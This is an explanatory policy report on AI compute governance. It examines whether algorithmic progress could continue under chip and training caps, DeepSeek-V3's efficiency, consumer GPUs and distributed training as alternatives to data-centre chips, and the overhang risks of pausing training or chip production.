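Sanderson and colleagues asked whether models could still improve if the supply of compute stopped growing. They trained a simplified version of GPT-2 in two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and they counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the original model's final loss. A gain below 1x means the modification made training less efficient.

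| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of the tokens) | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | 0.52x | 0.96x |

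They classify the changes in the first three rows as independent of scale and the other two as dependent on it. The first three together gave a 3.5x gain, which shows that some improvements need hardly any hardware. But the gain fell to 1.8x in a model only about twice as large, which is a reason to doubt that these changes are independent of scale. The decline may not hold in longer runs, because these were only a twelfth of the length needed to train the full-size model properly.

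Critics objected to the test of scale-dependent methods. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model answer faster, but the experiment measured its effect on training. Neither it nor sparse attention produced a gain at either size, so the claim that such methods produce gains in large models depends on other researchers' results. Critics also thought the study addressed the wrong question. In their view, the important question under a cap is whether small experiments can reveal which methods will work at large scale, and researchers developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs that were tiny by today's standards.

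Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies to a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small runs and that algorithmic progress has not slowed although few runs worldwide reach the frontier. Josephson, one of the study's co-authors, accepts part of this but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. An export ban that left a country with tens of thousands of chips would not prevent experiments of that size, but a cap of 16 H100s per cluster would.

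### How many chips an invention takes

For each of the 36 innovations in his catalogue, Barnett estimated the compute and hardware used for the original paper, where the paper gave enough detail. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the innovations, and so would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2.

The surviving half includes the most valuable invention, the transformer. Its inventors used one machine with eight older GPUs, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, and 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat them in under two hours.

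Barnett's count could be too high or too low. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and the later work that proves a method at large scale often uses much more compute than the first test. Closed models, which he had to leave out, may contain ideas that took more compute to develop. But researchers with few chips would design experiments that need less compute and stop unpromising ones sooner.

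The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also grown by about 2.1x a year. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight would rule out far more than half of that year's innovations. But researchers may be using more chips because they have them rather than because the ideas require them, and the catalogue doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

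Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for experiments. These conclusions suit the policy position of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would restrict both chips and research.

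Barnett's optimism about small experiments is compatible with the finding that small runs gained little, as the transformer shows. Researchers could invent it on eight old GPUs, but it saved about 8x in the smallest runs and hundreds of times more compute in the largest. Barnett measures how much compute it takes to find an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute the idea saves at a given scale. The 3x a year figure describes developers who kept finding ideas and kept buying chips. Under a cap, researchers could still find many of the ideas, but some would save less compute.

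How much it would reduce their worth depends on why so many good algorithms favour large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate one possibility with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until training compute increases.

Alternatively, developers may have found methods for large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Some such methods may already exist. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering the training data helped when compute was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. We can't tell from past data which explanation is right, because the industry has never worked under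 a lasting cap.

### DeepSeek-V3

The most closely studied model from a company under chip restrictions is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that its full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on the company's 2,048 H800s. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many, and Sanderson and colleagues judge its performance comparable to or worse than DeepSeek-V3's.

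DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours than Meta because its model needed fewer operations to train. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token as Llama. The chips do not explain the difference, since the H800 is as fast as the H100 apart from its slower links. DeepSeek did not get more work out of each chip either, since dividing each model's estimated FLOP by its chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each DeepSeek chip and 340 trillion for each Meta chip.

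So the saving was mostly algorithmic, but a factor of 11 probably overstates DeepSeek's lead in methods:

- Meta had chosen a conventional design, so the comparison is with one competitor, not with the best methods of the time.
- The two companies used different data and different training after the first stage, and both affect test results.
- The hours are DeepSeek's own figure, which some people doubt.
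- The figure covers the final training and leaves out the experiments that led to it.

The experiments could matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and another that puts the share at a similar level at Chinese companies. If the share was also 10% at DeepSeek, its whole research effort took about 28 million chip-hours, nearly as many as Llama's final training alone.

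People have drawn opposite lessons from the model. Sanderson and colleagues take it as evidence that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. The Brookings commentary suggests that the chip shortage produced the model's efficiency. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, and expects controls to slow the discovery and testing of others. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

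DeepSeek-V3 is a poor test of tight limits, because its H800s were nearly as good for training as the chips that the first export rule covered. The run also used three times the compute that the draft treaty would allow. Its result shows that a company with 2,048 fast chips can come close to one with many more, but it is weak evidence about what a laboratory with 16 could do.

Chinese models from 2026 support the same conclusion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, Xiaomi reported in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model performance, just ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis gave the leading American model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. After four years of export controls, Chinese developers were still building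 strong models, but better algorithms had not closed the gap with the leading American one.

These scores do not show how much of the Chinese progress came from algorithms, since the companies could also use stockpiled, smuggled, rented and domestic chips. If the leaked transcript of Liang's remarks to investors is genuine, he was still complaining of a chip shortage in 2026, which suggests that efficient methods had not made up for it.

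### Sixteen H100s after three years

The estimates have very different consequences for a cap on cluster size. Take 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, which is realistic for a well-run cluster, the time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. The drafters' own figure of two years assumes faster 8-bit training.

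Now suppose algorithms improve for three years while the 16 chips stay the same. The cluster would then need less compute to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain after three years | Compute needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| Doubling every 13 months | 6.8x | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |
| 3x a year | 27x | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10 weeks |
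| 6x a year | 216x | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 days |
| 60x a year | 216,000x | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 12 minutes |

Forethought calculated the 13-month doubling using projections from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, comparing two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400x, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155x, doubling about every 13 months. These totals cover a different period from the 3,360x figure and depend just as much on extrapolation.

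Forethought's rate applies to runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the size in the example, and a different fixed scale would give a different rate. Almost all of the improvement comes from the switch to the transformer alone. Another invention of that importance could bring the gain all at once, but without one, doubling would take far longer than 13 months.

The last row is hard to believe. If a developer follows the usual advice of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is enough to train a model with 200 million parameters on 4 billion tokens of text. For the last row to be right, that model would have to match one trained on more than 200,000 times as much compute. A rate of 60x may describe how quickly developers caught up with particular models in particular years, but it is a bad basis for estimating progress over three years in a row.

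Even without that row, the time ranges from eight days to nine months. At nine months, inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing an illegal project before it finished. At 6x a year, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP, and the draft treaty requires no inspection below that level.

### What scale-dependence means for caps and research bans

In August 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, challenged the 3x figure behind the draft treaty's restrictions on research. If most past gains depended on growing compute, that figure is too high for a world where compute stays fixed. A hard cap on compute would then remain effective for longer than its supporters expect, and governments would have less need to ban or monitor research. By the same reasoning, slowing algorithmic progress would be harder while compute keeps growing, because each increase in scale makes the best methods easier to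 notice.

The argument matters because research bans are the most intrusive part of the draft treaty and the hardest to enforce. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 13 months, the hundredfold fall in the compute needed that worries the drafters would take just over seven years instead of four. Three extra years would help a government that plans to lower its cap gradually or build better inspection methods, but they are not enough for the drafters, who think the restrictions may have to last for decades.

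Forethought may understate its case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts mixture of experts as a fixed 2x gain, while two other studies that Forethought cites estimate 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰. The two studies' estimates differ, but both find that the gain increases with compute.

Forethought also gives a reason for caution on the other side. If each level of compute makes new methods worth discovering, past progress is weak evidence of how many remain at the level where a government caps compute. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would be well above the scale at which anyone has carefully tested these ideas, and developers would keep all the benefits that the transformer already brings at that size.

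The largest gap in the evidence is post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training. The 2024 study, Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, and Barnett all leave it out. Yet much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models, which this training produces, was equivalent to using 10x more pre-training compute, although such models cost much more to run. Studies that use benchmark scores include these gains without separating them, which may partly explain why their estimates are 6x or 10x a year rather than 3x.

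Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model must solve a task at least occasionally before it can learn from success, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how gains from reinforcement learning vary with compute, and Forethought acknowledges that some of its conclusions depend on the curve's shape.

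An experiment would be difficult to design. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may be that models get better at tasks unlike those they were trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The result also depends on every earlier stage of training, so researchers would have to control for the data and methods used at each one.

How well a cap on training compute works depends heavily on whether post-training needs scale. Anyone can download strong open models, and the draft treaty would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, which sixteen H100s could do in six months. If reinforcement learning works well with that much compute, a small laboratory could keep improving such a model without a large training run.

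## Can consumer GPUs replace data-centre chips?

A laboratory that cannot get data-centre chips may still be able to buy gaming cards, which US export rules treat more leniently. If enough of these cards could do the same work, limits on data-centre chips would achieve much less. So far, gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips in training large models, but a single card can run surprisingly good models that have already been trained.

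### What separates the two kinds of card

| | H100 (data centre) | RTX 4090 (consumer) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 24 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 1,008 |
| Fastest link to another chip (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 64 |
| 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 165 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,832 | 5,286 |
| Price | About $31,000 in 2025 | $1,599 at launch in 2022 |

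The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights. An RTX 4090 can therefore hold at most 1.5 billion parameters during training, and an H100 about 5 billion. Anyone training a larger model has to split this data across several chips, which constantly exchange it. H100s in one server do this over a dedicated link that is about 14 times as fast as the general-purpose expansion slots RTX 4090s use.

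Some of these differences reflect manufacturing costs, since the H100 has a larger die and uses expensive high-bandwidth memory. Others are business decisions. Nvidia also sells the RTX 4090's chip design in a data-centre card, the L40S, which has twice the RTX 4090's memory and more than twice the 16-bit speed shown for it in the table. The previous generation's equivalent, the RTX 3090, had a connector for a fast link to a second card, but Nvidia left the connector out of the RTX 4090. Nvidia's consumer driver licence also bars most data-centre use.

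The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that manufacturers have an incentive to make gaming cards worse at large AI workloads, so that companies buy more expensive products. That incentive could weaken if gaming cards became the only chips that American firms could sell to Chinese AI developers. IAPS also cites news reports of Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards or rebuild them for servers. It considers the remaining problems, such as driver software and the lack of a warranty, manageable with a lot of engineering work.

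### How many gaming cards equal 16 H100s

Measured by TPP, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s equals about 48 RTX 4090s. The gaming cards would cost about $77,000 at their launch price, compared with about $500,000 for the H100s. But TPP overstates what the cards can do in training, because it uses a chip's highest score, which the RTX 4090 reaches only when it adds up results at low precision. Training normally keeps these sums at 32 bits, which halves the card's speed but not the H100's. At the 16-bit speeds in the table, it would take 96 cards to match 16 H100s.

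TPP also doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips. 48 RTX 4090s have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, almost as much as the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s, but it is spread over three times as many chips with much slower connections between them. A cluster can therefore have the same TPP as another and still spend far more of its time waiting for data. In November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI published an index for inference hardware that counts memory and connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

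### The stockpiling simulation

IAPS simulated what would happen if Chinese buyers tried to collect as many high-end gaming cards as possible by 2035. It used three scenarios:

- In the baseline, they import cards legally but avoid buying so many that the United States tightens its rules. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards stays the same.
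- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because Washington would probably respond, and treats the result as an upper limit.
- With improved enforcement, they have less access to legal imports and also have to rely on smuggling.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimates that data-centre GPUs would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025 and five times faster in 2035.

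The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the frontier, and would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China makes itself.

The forecast for the size of the stockpile runs to 2035, so it is too early to test. The comparison with GPT-5 cannot be checked either, because OpenAI released the model in August 2025 but has not published its training compute. Several other parts of the study can be checked against later events.

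The speed gap seems to have widened faster than IAPS expected. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the B200 data-centre GPU has a TPP of about 36,000, already 5.4 times the roughly 6,700 of the top gaming card, the RTX 5090. TPP only roughly measures speed in real training runs, which is what IAPS forecast, but the change is in the direction it predicted.

Matching GPT-4 is also much less impressive now. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. Replicating GPT-4 with only gaming cards would still be a large project, and anyone who managed it would be years behind the leading developers.

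IAPS expected demand for gaming cards in China to depend mainly on the supply of domestic chips, but also on smuggling and foreign cloud services. Domestic chips are still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But smugglers have supplied many better chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about two million RTX 4090s by TPP. Buyers who can get smuggled data-centre chips have little reason to build a supercomputer from gaming cards, but stricter enforcement against smuggling could make gaming cards more attractive.

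IAPS advises the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep the legal distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now. A purely technical definition would be better in principle, but chip designers could build products that fall just outside it, and IAPS knows of no proposed definition that solves this problem. The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia designed to stay just below a TPP limit, shows how quickly a company can do this. IAPS instead wants officials to track where the cards go and to refuse exceptions both for blacklisted buyers and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. This seems reasonable as long as officials review each new generation of cards, since a fixed exemption covers more capable hardware every few years.

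### Training over the internet

The simulation assumes that one buyer collects the cards in data centres. With distributed training, thousands of people might instead keep their cards at home and train one model over the internet.

The main obstacle is slow home internet, because chips normally exchange corrections to the weights after every training step. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. The training would need about 235,000 exchanges and last about 5,000 years.

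Researchers have made this far more practical by communicating less often and sending less each time. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the participants combine their changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters whose participants combined their changes every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduces the data by a factor of

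(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A full set of changes would have been 288 gigabytes, but each participant uploaded only about 2 gigabytes per round. Each participant stored the changes it left out and added them to later rounds.

These methods make training somewhat less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of participants. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

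The table compares several models trained over the internet with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Except for INTELLECT-1, which has a published figure, the totals are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 8,000x |
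| Node0-7.5B (2025) | More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 300,000x |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000x |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Mixed, including home cards | 2.7 × 10²² | 18,000x |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | Mixed, including home cards | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000x |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work at the company behind the model, acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled because the models used different data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs; 72B distributed training run* that people would have enjoyed using such a model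 in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant-72B is also weak evidence about home computers. Anyone could join its training without permission, but each participant needed at least eight B200s. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by TPP, so a single participant's machine would have exceeded the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters.

The runs with gaming cards are much smaller. Pluralis, a company that develops distributed training, splits each model between participants so that no single card must hold all of it. It used consumer-grade GPUs around the world to train Node0-7.5B, but on only 36.6 billion tokens, according to its *What is Agora?* Pluralis-8B used far more data, but at one point during that run Pluralis' dashboard showed the company itself supplying 92% of the computing power. For the same theoretical computing power, the network processed about 63%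 as many tokens per second as a server with eight H100s.

Cruz reports a similar speed for a larger project in *Orion-100B*, where an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model reached roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-centre setup. The run used single A100s in different places, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it is also weak evidence about gaming cards. The figure is the developer's own, and high speed early in a run does not show how good the finished model would be.

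### Could home computers reach the frontier?

Aarne and Petrie think it is "unlikely to ever be feasible" to train models that are very powerful for their time across large numbers of home computers. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology. It does not expect slow connections to limit the size of distributed runs soon, because researchers have not yet combined all the available methods. But it doubts that such projects can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

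These views are closer than they sound, because Epoch AI considers networks of small data centres, which have better chips and connections, as well as home computers. Its comparison with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers for protein simulations, is more relevant to gaming cards. The project peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. Training would be slower in practice, because computers training one model have to keep exchanging results, while those simulating proteins can work largely independently.

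The main argument that consumer GPUs could replace data-centre chips is that distributed training is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the largest distributed runs had grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with about 5x for frontier training. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. That looks doubtful, because the early projects were so small that they were easy to outgrow. Epoch AI put the largest distributed runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2025, and none of the 2026 runs in the table exceeded that.

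*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), written by developers who want distributed training to succeed, argues that networks of smaller participants could train capable models if researchers can divide training into separate tasks that suit consumer hardware, which is still unproven. Clark suspected in Import AI's *100b distributed training run; decentralized robots; AI myths* (2025) that centralised training would always be better because it spends less time on communication, but he also thought distributed methods were substantially closing the gap. Ansari warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

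Covenant-72B's distributed training run used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty would ban training, and almost 50 times the 10²² FLOP at which it would require inspection. If better algorithms made runs of that size dangerous, networks of small clusters would be a problem even while they remained far behind the largest companies. On present evidence, such runs would still require participants with good hardware.

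Reinforcement learning may suit small machines better than pre-training does, because different computers can make the model's many attempts at a task independently. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that these attempts often take more than 90% of training time. The company uses Apple computers for the attempts and a data-centre GPU to update the weights, because gaming cards have too little memory for larger models. In an earlier project, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Home hardware could therefore help improve published models before it can train competitive ones from scratch.

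Large companies also train models across several sites, but they own the data centres and connect them with fast fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across a dozen such sites, which would draw 10 gigawatts in total. Governments can find sites of that size much more easily than thousands of home computers.

### Running frontier-level models on one card

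Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. In the latest systematic measurement, with data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single top gaming GPU matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first calculated how large a model could fit on a card:

memory used = weights + stored context + overhead

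A parameter stored at 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes, including some extra data. Of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory, the researchers set aside roughly 7 for the text the model is working on and 2 for other software, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. The limit for an RTX 4090 is about 27 billion.

They then compared the best models below these limits with the best models of any size, using trend lines for four measures of performance.

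| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090 consumer GPU, scored 74%.

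The real gap may be longer. Developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, which might explain why the lag is greatest in users' preferences. Epoch AI also assumed a context of about 8,000 tokens, while a reasoning model may write 20,000 before it answers. Keeping that many tokens in memory takes about 16 gigabytes, which would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Agents that work for hours need even more context, so they are probably harder to run on one card than these tests suggest.

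The measurement is also more than a year old. If the lag has stayed the same, a model running on a gaming card in December 2026 can match the leading models of December 2025 to June 2026 on similar tests, but this is an extrapolation. In the data up to 2025, the small models' user-preference scores rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap was not obviously widening.

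### Why inference matters even if home training fails

Someone can misuse a model without training it. According to *The Closing Window*, a few GPUs can be enough to run a frontier model, and within a year distillation and better small models can reduce the requirement to one gaming card. Once a model's weights are public, restrictions on training do not stop people from using it.

The number of cards still matters for some dangers. An RTX 5090's memory delivers about 1,800 gigabytes a second, and a 40-billion-parameter model has to read about 22 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the card can produce at most about 80 tokens per second for a single conversation. That is plenty for someone seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Replacing a large team of AI researchers would take many copies working at once, and usually larger models, so limits on data-centre chips would still restrict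 that use.

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use gaming cards to run or fine-tune models, but would probably still exempt the cards from their proposed controls. They expect secure chips in data centres to stop criminals from getting the weights of the most powerful models. This argument depends on developers keeping those weights private. Epoch AI's lag exists because companies publish the weights of models that are only somewhat behind the frontier.

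If a future model were too dangerous for public use, restricting new gaming cards would probably come too late, because governments could not practically recall the ones people already own. Protecting the model's weights, or not publishing them, would be more effective. For new hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on features such as fast networking, or incentives to sell more chips in devices like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. Most players would lose little, but people who also use their gaming cards for research or 3D design would lose more. Even mild limits on gaming cards could meet strong resistance.

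## What happens when only one side is stopped?

Many of these restrictions would hold back either chips or software while the other kept improving, and some would be temporary. Researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang. If governments stop large training runs while factories keep making more and better chips, developers can train a much larger model when the ban ends than they could when it began. If governments stop the supply of chips while researchers keep finding better algorithms, developers will get more out of each new chip when production resumes.

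### The argument that a pause backfires

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask chipmakers to stop production. Opponents argued that such a pause would make AI more dangerous. Developers usually increase the size of their training runs in steps, which gives researchers and governments a chance to find problems in one generation of models before the next arrives. After a pause, developers could skip several steps.

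How large the jump would be depends on what grows during the pause and for how long:

jump = (growth per year)^(years of pause)

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for five years and then lift the ban completely. If only price-performance improves, at the older estimate of 1.3x a year, the largest run could jump by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7x, when the ban ends. The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown much faster, by about 2.5x a year according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the jump would be 2.5⁵, or about 98x. The table adds two rates between these and compares the results with five years without a ban. It assumes that training runs take as long after the ban as before it.

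| What grows for five years | Rate per year | Jump | Largest run afterwards (FLOP) | Equivalent growth at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, older estimate | 1.3x | 3.7x | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 10 months |
| Price-performance, newer estimate | 1.49x | 7.3x | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 15 months |
| One company's chip stock, at OpenAI's recent rate | 2.2x | 52x | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 2 years 5 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5x | 98x | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 2 years 10 months |
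| Training runs without a ban | 5x | 3,125x | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 5 years |

The first two rows assume that a developer's chip budget is the same after the ban as before it. The next two assume that companies keep building larger clusters for five years, although nobody is allowed to use them for a record training run. The overhang is therefore small if chip buying stops during the pause and large if it continues.

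People who favour a pause reply that demand for chips would fall. A company has less reason to build a giant training cluster if it can't use one, and lower sales would leave chipmakers less money to develop better chips. But companies would probably keep buying some chips, because they also need them to run finished models for customers. A ban with a fixed end date would also give them a reason to stock up shortly before it expired. The true figure is probably between 3.7x and 98x, but nobody has good evidence on where in that range it falls.

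Growth of 2.5x a year may not last even without a ban. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to build a cluster. OpenAI's chip stock has been growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be ready around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

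The overhang argument was weak against the six-month pause that people were debating in 2023. Growth of 2.5x a year produces a jump of only 1.6x in that time, which is less than four months of ordinary growth in training runs. The argument is a more serious objection to a pause of several years.

### Gradual restarts and the value of delay

A government that can stop training runs can also let them resume slowly. If it raised the limit fivefold each year after a five-year ban, developers would need almost three years to use up a 98x overhang, and models would grow no faster than they do now. But this works only if the government, or group of governments, is still in control when the ban ends. If a treaty collapses because one member withdraws or goes to war, nobody is left to manage the restart.

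Delay may also be useful even if a jump follows. In the example, the developer would have 98 times as much compute, still far less than the 3,125 times it might have reached without a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". The value of that time depends on how people use it. Governments could write laws and build inspection systems during a pause. Safety researchers could keep studying existing models, but they could not test their methods on the larger models that would appear soon after the pause ended.

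### Overhangs in other technologies

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for overhangs, cases in which progress paused while the technology's inputs kept improving, and then sped up until it caught up with the old trend. It found that overhangs are uncommon.

The land speed record was a partial exception. John Cobb drove at 394 miles per hour in 1947, and nobody went faster until 1963. Drivers then began using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, and by 1965 the record was 600 miles per hour. The rapid gains did not last, and few people put much effort into the sport. Still, the case resembles AI in that other customers paid for better engines, just as gamers and scientists pay for some of the improvement in GPUs.

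Readers suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another example, because the United States built few warships while the treaty was in force and a huge number afterwards. The AI Impacts researcher then examined tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. But some of the figures turned out to be wrong by about a factor of ten, and the Second World War is a simpler explanation for the American shipbuilding after the treaty.

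This search is only mild evidence against assuming that a pause must end in a jump, because countries have rarely paused an important technology. AI results also depend unusually directly on one input, since a developer can use more chips for a larger training run without inventing anything.

### When chips stop and algorithms continue

Algorithms could improve a great deal during a five-year halt in chip production. If their efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 243. If it doubled every 13 months, the slower rate Forethought derived for fixed compute, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 25.

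Most of that gain would come during the halt rather than all at once after it, because developers could use each new method immediately on the chips they already had. The exceptions are scale-dependent methods, which might seem unimportant until someone tried them on a much larger cluster. A ban on large training runs would leave more of these gains undiscovered, because developers could not test such methods at scale even on their existing chips.

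After a halt on chip production, the supply of new chips would also recover slowly, because manufacturers would need time to restart factories and build up production. Chips that accumulated in data centres during a training ban, however, could be used as soon as the ban ended. A halt on chips therefore carries less risk of a sudden jump than a halt on training.

Halting only hardware might also slow AI considerably while the halt lasted. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect of slower growth in compute, using OpenAI's spending since 2018 and the company's forecasts up to 2030. In its scenario, AI systems that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The scenario is mainly illustrative and models a slowdown rather than a halt, but better algorithms do not make up for the missing compute in it.

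### The plan to grow chips and slow algorithms

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes letting hardware grow while holding back software. It is a fictional history of the next 14 years, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

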